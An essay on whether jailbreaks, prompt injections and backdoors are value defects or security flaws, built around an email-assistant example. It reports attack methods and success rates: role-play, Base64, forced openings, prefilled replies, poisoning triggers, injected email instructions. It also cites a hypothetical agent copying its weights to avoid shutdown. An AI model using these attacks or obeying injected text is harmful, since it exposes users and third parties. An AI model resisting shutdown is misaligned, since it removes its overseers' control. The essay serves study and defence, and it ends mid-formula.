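# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors: alignment failures, security vulnerabilities or both?

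## What are jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors?

Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors are three ways of making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a model into doing something that its safeguards against harmful use should prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that is hidden in material the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and that the model then obeys. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted in the model before deployment and that appears only when triggered by a word, a phrase or some other condition.

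Researchers disagree about what sort of failure jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors are. Some see them as signs that training left the model with defective values. Others see them as software vulnerabilities, like the flaws that let intruders into a bank's website, and still others think they are both. Knowing roughly how a chat model is made and what it receives as input helps explain why the question is hard.

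### How a chat model works

A chat model starts as a neural network with no skills. In pretraining, the developer runs it over a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The network learns a probability p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) for every candidate token x_t. To produce longer text, the model repeats this step, adding each new token to the end of the sequence before predicting the next one. A model fresh from pretraining will continue either a cake recipe or a bomb-making manual, and it has no settled tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

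Both tendencies come from further training. The developer shows the model many examples of requests with good answers (instruction training), then usually has people compare alternative answers and adjusts the weights towards the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety training uses the same methods to teach refusal. Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, a post for the security company Pillar, lists weapons, malware and breaches of the provider's policies as typical subjects. The model refuses because it has learned to continue certain texts with a refusal, not because the software first checks the request against a separate set of rules inside the model. Many developers therefore add safeguards around the model, such as a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies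 as dangerous.

The company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before anything the user types. The company may also connect the model to tools. To read a file, for example, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software fetches the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads. A model that works through a task in many such steps is called an agent.

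The model receives the system prompt, the user's question, its own earlier replies and whatever the tools have fetched as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is another learned tendency. The formula above has no term for who wrote x_17. As Fogel puts it, the model cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from instructions inside an email that the user wants summarised. In security engineering, principals are the parties whose instructions a system is supposed to follow (here, the developer, the deploying company and the user), and a trust boundary is the line between inputs that may give instructions and inputs that may not. A language model has this boundary only to the extent that it has learned it in training.

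### One email assistant, three attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on an outside developer's model. The company uses a system prompt to instruct the assistant to help employees with their correspondence, and gives it tools to search the mailbox, read attachments, open shared files and send mail.

In the first case, an employee asks the assistant to write malware, and it refuses. The employee then presents the request as part of a story, or has the assistant play a character who is supposedly exempt from the usual rules. Getting the assistant to write the malware this way, even after several attempts, is called a jailbreak. A technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.

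In the second case, a prompt injection, the employee does nothing wrong. A stranger sends the company an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email and forwards the invoices. The hidden instruction need not look sinister. Fogel's example is an instruction to include the subject lines of the user's last ten messages in a reply, which would be an ordinary request from the user but is a problem because it came from someone else.

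The third attack began before the company bought the assistant. Someone put documents on the web that pair a certain phrase with sending files elsewhere. The developer collected those documents as training data, and the model learned the association. Placing harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning, and it is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. The assistant passes the company's tests and works well for months, but when the phrase appears in a message, it leaks confidential files.

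The second and third cases can look the same in the company's logs, since in both an email arrives and files go out. But the injected email contains an instruction, which another model might also obey, whereas the trigger phrase isn't an instruction, and a model without the backdoor would ignore it.

A statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want is a threat model. The three attacks have quite different ones:

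| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | An outsider who can get text in front of the model | Someone who can influence the training data or the model itself |
| When | During use | During use | Before deployment; the effect comes during use, with the trigger |
| Through which input | The user's own prompts | Emails, web pages, documents, tool results | Training data or altered weights, later the trigger |
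| Who suffers the harm | Mostly third parties, such as the malware's victims | The user and the deploying company | Anyone who deploys or uses the model |
| What the attacker gains | Help that the safeguards withhold | The use of the assistant's access and tools | A hidden means of control, ready for later |
| The email assistant | Writes malware for an employee | Forwards invoices to a stranger | Leaks files when a phrase appears |

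Real attacks do not always fit one category. An injected email can carry a jailbreak if the attacker wants something that the model would refuse even to its own user. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the overriding instructions. If a company's system prompt limits the assistant to work correspondence and an employee gets it to write limericks, the employee has overridden the company's instructions, but no safeguard against harm has failed. If the employee gets it to write malware, people use both "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" to describe what happened. The history of the terms explains much of this confusion.

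### Where the names come from

"Jailbreak" and "backdoor" are older than language models. Phone owners used "jailbreak" for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from their own devices, and security engineers used "backdoor" for a concealed way into a system that avoids the normal login. "Prompt injection" dates from September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such a trick.

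The software developer Simon Willison named the attack the next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was concerned about programs built on GPT-3 that made their prompts by joining a fixed instruction from the programmer to whatever the user had typed. He thought this resembled SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting in user input, such as a username. An attacker can enter text that closes the command early and adds another, which might delete a whole table. The database runs both commands because it receives them as a single string. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the username to the database separately, so that the username can never act as a command. Willison hoped that language models could also take instructions and data separately, but seven months later he added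 a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture.

On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers quickly used prompt injection to make it reveal its hidden instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The next day, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

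In those early cases, the attacker addressed the model themselves, which came to be called "direct" prompt injection once the indirect form had a name. The indirect form matters most for an email assistant. Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023 as an attack in which someone puts instructions in content that the application will later retrieve, and another person's request triggers them. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) credits Kai Greshake with discovering this form and notes that a company called Preamble probably found prompt injection before Goodside but did not publicise it at first.

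Meanwhile people had begun to use "prompt injection" for any prompt that made a model misbehave. Willison (2024) objected in a post of 5 March titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the two definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting the way it joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Willison insisted that an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined. By this definition, a person typing into a model with no system prompt and no documents can jailbreak it but cannot carry out a prompt injection.

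The definition persuaded some specialists who had used the terms differently. Schulhoff admitted he had been wrong, and Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* traces the change to an exchange on X. Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, another well-known jailbreaker doubted that it counted as prompt injection, and Willison explained how he distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking.

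His definition still overlaps with that of a jailbreak. The email assistant has a system prompt, and the employee's message is joined to it, so the malware request could satisfy both definitions. Calling it a jailbreak makes clear that the employee defeated the safeguard. On the same principle, "prompt injection" without an adjective is best kept for instructions that reach the model in someone else's material.

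### How OWASP and MITRE group them

The two catalogues that security teams consult most differ on this. One is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. The other is ATLAS, which covers attack techniques against AI systems and comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

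Fogel reports that OWASP's 2025 edition classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the edition's ten entries, with prompt injection first, data and model poisoning as a separate entry lower down, and no entry for jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. That description is broad enough to include jailbreaks, and it covers all of the employee's tricks, including the limericks.

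Backdoors fit best under OWASP's entry for poisoning. Bugcrowd's *OWASP Top 10 Security Threats Facing AI Systems*, which uses the earlier edition's numbering, describes poisoning as manipulating training data to change a model's behaviour on a trigger. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the new edition's entry also covers subversion of fine-tuning (later rounds of training on a finished model). OWASP has separate lists for language models and agents. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the first applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the second applies once the model has tools and memory and can initiate actions. An email assistant that can send mail is roughly on the border between the two, and OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

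MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) separates jailbreaks from prompt injection, whereas OWASP merges them. Release 2026.07 lists "LLM Prompt Injection" and "LLM Jailbreak" as two techniques, each with its own number. Fogel's December 2025 description of ATLAS as folding jailbreaks into prompt injection does not fit this release. The two entries still overlap, because prompt injection includes direct injection, and MITRE lists generating harmful content among the uses of direct injection. The jailbreak entry also covers methods other than prompting, such as altering a model's weights to remove its refusals. MITRE calls a prompt injection "triggered" if it stays inactive in the victim's environment until a user's action or some event sets it off. This is not a backdoor, because the instruction is in the text and the model is an ordinary one.

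In their literature survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks another way, by the direction in which data and models affect each other. They put jailbreaks in the same class as poisoning because both involve hostile data acting on a model. Jailbreaks are therefore grouped with prompt injection in one scheme and with poisoning in another, and have their own category in a third. I would not read any of these schemes as a finding about what a jailbreak is. OWASP sorts risks for people who build applications, while MITRE sorts the moves an attacker can make, and a grouping that suits one purpose may be awkward for the other.

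### Alignment, robustness, safety and security

MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to override its "safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails", and classifies the technique under tactics such as privilege escalation, a term from computer security. Safety, alignment, guardrails and security mean different things.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's learned aims and dispositions match what its developers intended. A model can therefore be misaligned without any attacker. For example, an email assistant that flatters its users because training rewarded flattery is misaligned even if everyone who builds and uses it means well.

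Robustness is the degree to which a model behaves as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile, such as a garbled email or one written to deceive. A model may behave just as its developers intended on all ordinary email and still not be very robust.

Safety is the broadest of the four. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm, whatever the source. An assistant that deletes a folder because of a misunderstanding has a safety problem, even though no attacker was involved.

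Security means protecting a system against adversaries, who try to make it do things without authority. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets them succeed. Engineers traditionally divide what they protect into confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the data or the system's workings without permission) and availability (the system works when its legitimate users need it). ATLAS refers to all three when describing the harm attackers do to AI systems.

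Forwarding the invoices clearly breached confidentiality. The backdoor violates the model's integrity during training, long before any file leaks. An injected email that made the assistant stop answering would be an attack on availability. The malware case is harder to classify. The employee was entitled to use the assistant, and no company file leaked, changed or became unreachable, but the employee got around a limit that the developer had set on what the model would write. People disagree about whether that limit is more like a security control or a person's moral scruple.

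## What would make such a failure a defect of values rather than a vulnerability?

An employee who talks the email assistant past the developer's limit on malware has exposed something wrong with the model's values if that limit is like a moral scruple, but has found a vulnerability if it is more like a lock. Researchers use at least five different questions to decide which it is, often without saying which question they are using.

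| Question | Suggests a defect of values | Suggests a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure need an adversary? | No, it happens in ordinary use | Yes, somebody has to attack |
| Whose rule does the model break? | The developer's rules about harm | The system's rules about who may see or do what |
| Did the model register that the act was wrong? | Yes, and it went ahead | No, it misjudged the situation |
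| Did anyone gain authority they did not have? | No | Yes |
| Where does the remedy lie? | In the model's training | In the system around the model |

A single failure can land in both columns, depending on the question.

### Does the failure need an adversary?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the two fields by intent. They treat safety as concerning unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and security as concerning deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check that it matches. This doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems need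 different tools even when the damage is the same, because an attacker, unlike noise, can adapt to a defence.

On this view, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, and an assistant that forwards invoices because of the stranger's email has a security problem. Both classifications seem right. The medical case also shows that a failure without an adversary isn't necessarily a defect of values, since a model can give bad advice out of ignorance.

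The question is harder to answer when a person has bad intentions but uses no trick. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had trained these models further on subjects such as mathematics and code, without intending to weaken their refusals. The base models, which lacked this extra training, produced harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of those cases, the written reasoning contained an excuse the user had never offered, for example that the user might be a security professional testing defences. These were fairly small, openly available models, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

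Whether this failure needed an adversary depends on whether a malicious question counts as an attack, which the division by intent leaves open. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security matter, and someone who asks how to steal credit card details presumably means to misuse the answer. But the request was in plain words, and harmless training, not an attacker, had weakened the model's refusals.

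The need for an adversary is also a matter of degree. One model may fail when asked a plain question, another when given a story, and a third only after thousands of automated attempts. A commenter on the forum post *Eliciting bad contexts* worried that enough optimisation will make any language model output almost anything. The commenter cited an estimate that controlling the embedding at a single position (the list of numbers that represents one token inside the model) is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. A failure that takes this much interference is very weak evidence about the model's values. The post says it still makes sense to look for bad behaviour that does not depend on a jailbreak, but acknowledges that defining such behaviour is subtle.

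### Whose rule does the model break?

An email assistant is supposed to follow the developer's usage policy, serve its user's interests, and obey the company's rules about who may read or send what. Some failures violate only one of these requirements. Writing the employee's malware violates the usage policy, but the employee wanted it and no access rule forbids it. Showing one employee another's private mail breaks an access rule, even if the contents are innocent. The injected email is harder to classify because forwarding the invoices harms the user, breaks the company's access rules, and goes against the developer's intention that the model ignore strangers' instructions.

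"Aligned" can mean aligned with different people, such as the user or the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned artificial general intelligence would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though in principle some approaches need not. A system that does what people want is useful to people who want to do harm. A model that writes malware on request does what the user wants, and it is misaligned only by the standard of a developer who wanted it to refuse.

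Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build this distinction into a formal definition. Let p be the user's prompt and H_p a function that extracts the objective behind it, so that o₀ = H_p(p). Let O be the set of objectives that the agent may pursue at all. A prompt is a jailbreak attempt if

o₀ ∉ O.

In a direct prompt injection, the objective is in O but conflicts with o_system, the objective in the developer's or company's instructions. Siu and colleagues express this conflict using another function, H_Tr, which takes the agent's steps so far and an objective, and returns 1 if the steps serve the objective and 0 otherwise. The injection occurs when H_Tr returns 0 for o_system because the user asked the agent to put the user's commands first.

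Suppose a company tells its customer service agent never to reveal how it calculates prices, and a customer tells the agent to ignore that and explain the calculation. The agent could properly explain it to an internal auditor, so the objective belongs to O. The customer has only overridden the company's instruction, which makes this a direct prompt injection. Now suppose a researcher asks a biology agent how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The researcher is logged in and authorized to use the agent, but no job or setting would make the objective acceptable, so it lies outside O and the request is a jailbreak attempt. This distinction is clearer than the one in everyday usage, and it makes the employee's limericks a direct prompt injection and the malware a jailbreak.

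The difficulty is in saying what O contains. Siu and colleagues write at one point that the agent's safety alignment defines O, and later that safety training only approximates an ideal O. Imagine a model whose training left it willing to write malware for anyone. If the model's own training defines O, then malware is an allowed objective for that model, and nobody can jailbreak it into writing any. If O is an ideal, the training has missed it, which is more or less what misalignment means. (The notation has a related slip. Siu and colleagues define H_p as a function into O, so strictly speaking its result could never lie outside. They need a larger set that contains all objectives.)

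Only the ideal version of O is workable, and it requires someone to decide what belongs in the set. That will mostly be the developer, through the usage policy. The definition then identifies which rule a request would break, but not whether the model's respect for that rule is a value or a restriction. It also classifies the request rather than the response, so a user who plainly asks for malware and is refused has still attempted a jailbreak. The definition also leaves out harm that follows from an innocent request. Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, collected 413 harmless-looking questions to which a wrong but plausible answer could injure someone.

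### Did the model register that the act was wrong?

People often judge that someone who knowingly does wrong has worse values than someone who was deceived into it. The forum post *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* relies on this intuition when it points out that jailbroken models seem to know the rule they are breaking. One commenter replied that a model tricked by a sad story is still aligned.

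To apply the standard to a model, researchers record its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads. They look for one direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) uses such measurements to compare several kinds of jailbreak. Some weaken the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. Persuasion sometimes shifts the harmfulness signal itself, so that the activations mark the request as harmless. Two employees could therefore get the same malware through different jailbreaks, only one of which changed whether the activations marked the request as harmful.

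*HARC* (2026) looks at how far apart the two directions are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (v_harm · v_ref) / (‖v_harm‖ ‖v_ref‖),

where v_harm is the harmfulness direction and v_ref is the refusal direction. A value of 1 means that they coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the directions diverge most in the late layers of the network, and *HARC* reports a similar structure in five model families. If the directions are nearly at right angles, an input can lower the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal alone. *HARC* puts forward as a hypothesis that certain successful jailbreaks do this.

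The measurements show that information about harm was available inside the model when it complied, but they do not establish that the model knew complying was wrong, because that information may not play the part that a moral belief plays in a person. A spam filter may likewise give a message a high spam score and deliver it anyway because someone set the threshold badly, and we would call that a bug rather than weakness of will.

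The self-jailbreaking models are also hard to classify. In more than 85% of the cases where they invented an excuse, their written reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models whether the requests were safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. The models therefore seem to have recognised the harm, but at least one of them did not simply comply in spite of it. In the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, the internal signal of perceived harm was lower at the sentence containing the excuse, and artificially raising the signal just after that sentence restored refusals. The model had registered the harm and then misjudged it within the same answer. In a person we might call this rationalisation, and people disagree about how much blame that deserves.

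### Did anyone gain authority they did not have?

Security engineers traditionally ask whether an action was authorized, and for many failures that question is enough. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to list everyone's salary. The employee has no permission to open the personnel database, but the assistant does, because it also handles administrative work. If it runs the search, the employee has gained access through it. Engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its broad permissions for someone who lacks them. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, where R is the set of permitted pairs, (agent, database) is in R but (user, database) is not. The agent should have acted with the user's permissions. This explains the failure without a theory of the model's values, and the same search would have been fine on behalf of the head of personnel.

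An agent can also take authority for itself. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking agent that copies its own weights to an outside server so that nobody can shut it down, though no user or outsider asked it to. They classify this as a breach of authorisation, because the agent has no authority to set its own objectives, and also as the strongest form of misalignment. The cooking agent is about as clear an example of bad values as one could invent, so it would be odd to call its behaviour a vulnerability rather than a defect of values just because it breaches authorisation.

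People can also gain access to information without authorization when nobody has attacked the system. If a shopping assistant remembers one customer's grocery budget and mentions it to another, the second customer receives information they had no right to, although they never asked for it. This is a security failure if we classify it by authority, but an accident if we classify it by intent.

Even among plain attacks, it can be hard to say how much authority someone has gained. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user tells the cooking agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the agent obeys a line on the recipe page telling it which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user may choose the card. Yet the formula summarising their framework would allow it, because the formula permits an instruction from an unauthorised source if the resulting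 action serves the user's task, and they accept that paying with the card does.

The exception exists for a good reason. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, the user wants it to obey the website's instruction to bake at a certain temperature. The user has let the website direct the baking but not spend the user's money, and nobody wrote down that limit. A person would probably infer it. If a model doesn't, we return to the original question of whether the cause is a gap in the permissions or a failure to understand what the user wants.

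### Does the remedy lie in the model or in the system around it?

If retraining a model fixes a failure, that suggests something was wrong with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that retraining is the wrong remedy for most misuse. Their main example is phishing. An email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline is, as text, an ordinary work email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are better defences. More generally, they argue that safety depends on context, which an adversary can withhold from the model, so defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model.

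This question works well for phishing, but the essay's argument is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor write about misuse that requires no jailbreak, and they describe jailbreaks as potentially fixable. They think their argument applies less strongly to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which they want the model itself to refuse to produce. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that deciding which takes skill. That is fairly close to the essay's position once you include its exceptions.

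Self-jailbreaking appears to be a fault in the model itself. After Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, it refused over 95% of the requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning ability. But a remedy's success is weak evidence about what went wrong. If a company removes the assistant's tool for sending mail, the assistant can't email the invoices, whether the model was malicious, gullible or carrying a backdoor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment but recommends measures both in the model and around it for each. Against misuse, it includes safety measures in the model as well as access restrictions and monitoring. Against misalignment, it also includes monitoring and access control, because they can limit the harm even if the model is misaligned.

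Engineers reasonably use whatever fix works, and a security control may be the quickest protection against an agent with bad aims. So where they apply the fix often reflects cost and convenience as much as the cause of the failure.

### Robustness as a third answer

The five questions all assume that a failure is a matter of either values or security, but some researchers treat robustness as a separate category. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt treat robustness and alignment as separate problems within safety, so a model can lack robustness without having bad aims. Ji and colleagues, in their survey of AI alignment, instead make robustness one of the goals of alignment. By their definition, a model that gives way under attack is not fully aligned, whatever its aims are in ordinary use.

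Much of this disagreement is about words, since both groups could watch an employee extract malware from a model and agree about what happened at every step. But it also involves a factual question, whether training that improves a model's aims also makes the model harder to attack. If it reliably did, there would be less reason to distinguish defects of values from vulnerabilities.

The American standards agency NIST instead classifies attacks partly by what the attacker wants. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes three goals close to the traditional ones of security: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. For generative AI it adds a fourth, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Jailbreaking, a kind of direct prompting attack,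 belongs in this category. So does the employee's malware, which fits awkwardly under the other three.

Vassilev and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback among these technical restrictions, together with system prompts. On this view, a learned tendency to refuse is a restriction the owner has imposed, and getting around it is an attack. Lin and colleagues list the same training method under safety, as a way of aligning a model with human values. Both are right about what the training does, but NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks and leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. NIST can therefore classify a jailbreak as an attack without taking any position on the model's values.

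Vassilev and colleagues also describe a backdoor in which a planted word works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal groups this backdoor with jailbreaks, while classifying them by the stage of the attack groups it with poisoning.

Lin and colleagues divide safety from security by intent, but they think each can affect the other. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, so a breach of security becomes a failure of safety. More relevant here, a flaw in safety can also weaken security. They say that a model with "an overly trusting nature due to misaligned safety objectives" is easier to manipulate by prompt injection, and they call this an alignment problem. On their account, the stranger's email is a security matter because the stranger meant harm, but it may have worked because of how the model was aligned.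 Knowing the sender's intent therefore doesn't tell us why the assistant obeyed.

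## Does a jailbreak show that a model's values are defective?

An employee who gets the email assistant to write malware by putting the request in a story plainly means to get around the rules. But the employee's intent doesn't explain why the model complies with the story when it refuses the same request made directly. Whether the failure shows a defect in the model's values depends on why it complies.

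### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the starting point for most later work, proposes two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In one attack, the user asks a harmful question and tells the model to open its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. The model writes the phrase because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In pretraining text, a refusal would hardly ever follow such an opening, so the model goes on to answer the question. The attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of 32 test requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%.

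Their other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns skills in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. One such skill is reading Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when they were written in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, which protected it.

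Combinations of simple tricks worked best. An attacker who could choose among 28 attacks for each of 32 requests got harmful answers to all the requests from both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to none.

Nobody would deploy those models today, but researchers still use the two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for such failures are still not understood well enough. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* tests models with language games, which rewrite a sentence by a reversible rule, and finds that safety training is highly specific to a request's format. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model that resists several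 techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the weakness more precisely. They took harmful answers to harmful requests and compared a chat model with the base model behind it, one token at a time. At each position k they measured

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ),

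where x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. In the Llama and Gemma models they tested, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

How an answer begins strongly affects whether it is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started each answer for it with a short apology and refusal, the rate dropped to 2.1%. Supplying the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised the chat models' rate from almost zero to more than 50%. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised one chat model's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and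 changed its predictions most at the opening tokens.

Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training makes this shortcut easy. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, and once those reliably open with a refusal, training almost never includes an answer that has started badly.

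Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, inserted a short harmful statement at various points in the answers of three small open models, including points where the model was already refusing. The effect was strongest early on but persisted throughout the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, insertion raised the rate of harmful answers on one set of requests from 0.2% to 92%. Training the model on answers interrupted in this way lowered the rate under attack to about 4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore seems to come from particular training methods, and other methods can reduce it.

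It hasn't gone away, though. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from thirteen families. They wrote a passage of encouraging "reasoning" for each harmful request and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The passage raised the attack success rate by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points in the user's message and by 34.6 to 41.4 in the reply. One model's rate went from 0.6% to 96.5%. An employee using the email assistant could not normally write the start of its replies, but some providers let programmers do this, and anyone who runs an open model can do it too.

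### The argument for defective values

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws a conclusion about values from failures of this kind. It considers only requests that nobody could mistake for innocent ones, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The model knows that the request is bad. It has read a large part of the internet, and it seems to know this even while jailbroken.
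2. The training signal was right. No human rater marked a nerve agent recipe as a good answer.
3. The model refuses the request in its familiar form but complies when the user translates it into Zulu, puts it in the past tense or embeds it in a data file.
4. So the model has not adopted the rule against helping people to cause serious harm. It has learned narrower habits that gave the same results in training.

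Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A model trained with a correct signal learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions, and the resulting mismatch is called inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the signal itself rewards the wrong thing. Step 2 is meant to rule that out.

The post disputes "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values more or less naturally because the training text is full of them. It argues that if this were true, a rule so simple, so common in the text and so heavily reinforced in later training should be among the easiest to learn. AI companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to make models follow it. A person who understood the rule would recognise a nerve agent recipe in any language.

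A footnote rejects the objection that this is merely a lack of robustness, on the grounds that the models seem to know the rule they break. That reply depends on whether the models do know the rule.

### What the model knows

The activation measurements described earlier support this premise for some jailbreaks, but not for those that change the harmfulness signal too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the signal gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. But the signal is strong mainly when researchers insert, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The model therefore looks more like someone who would recognise the wrong if they stopped to check than someone who does wrong with full awareness.

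"Knows and does it anyway" is also an awkward description of how models respond to Park and Kim's insertions. Just before the insertion, the models' activations usually resembled those of a model that is refusing, but this gave no protection. In one model, the attack succeeded most often where the resemblance was greatest. As Park and Kim put it, "The model refused but did not resist." Their measurement concerns refusal, which isn't the same as judging something harmful. Still, a person would object if somebody put words into their mouth halfway through a refusal, whereas these models mostly carried on from the inserted words as if they had written them.

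One commenter on the post thinks it is a mistake to look for a single party that knows and decides. On this view, a language model can simulate many characters, and only a character can be aligned or misaligned. A role-play jailbreak replaces the helpful assistant with another character but leaves the assistant as well-meaning as before. The post's author accepted much of this but replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. In the author's view, if alignment came by default, it should be easy both to train a good character and to keep users from dislodging it. The commenter agreed that keeping the character in place is not easy with current models.

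### Whether the training signal was right

It is very likely true that no rater approved a nerve agent recipe. But raters' judgements of harmful requests are only part of what training optimises. In outline, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

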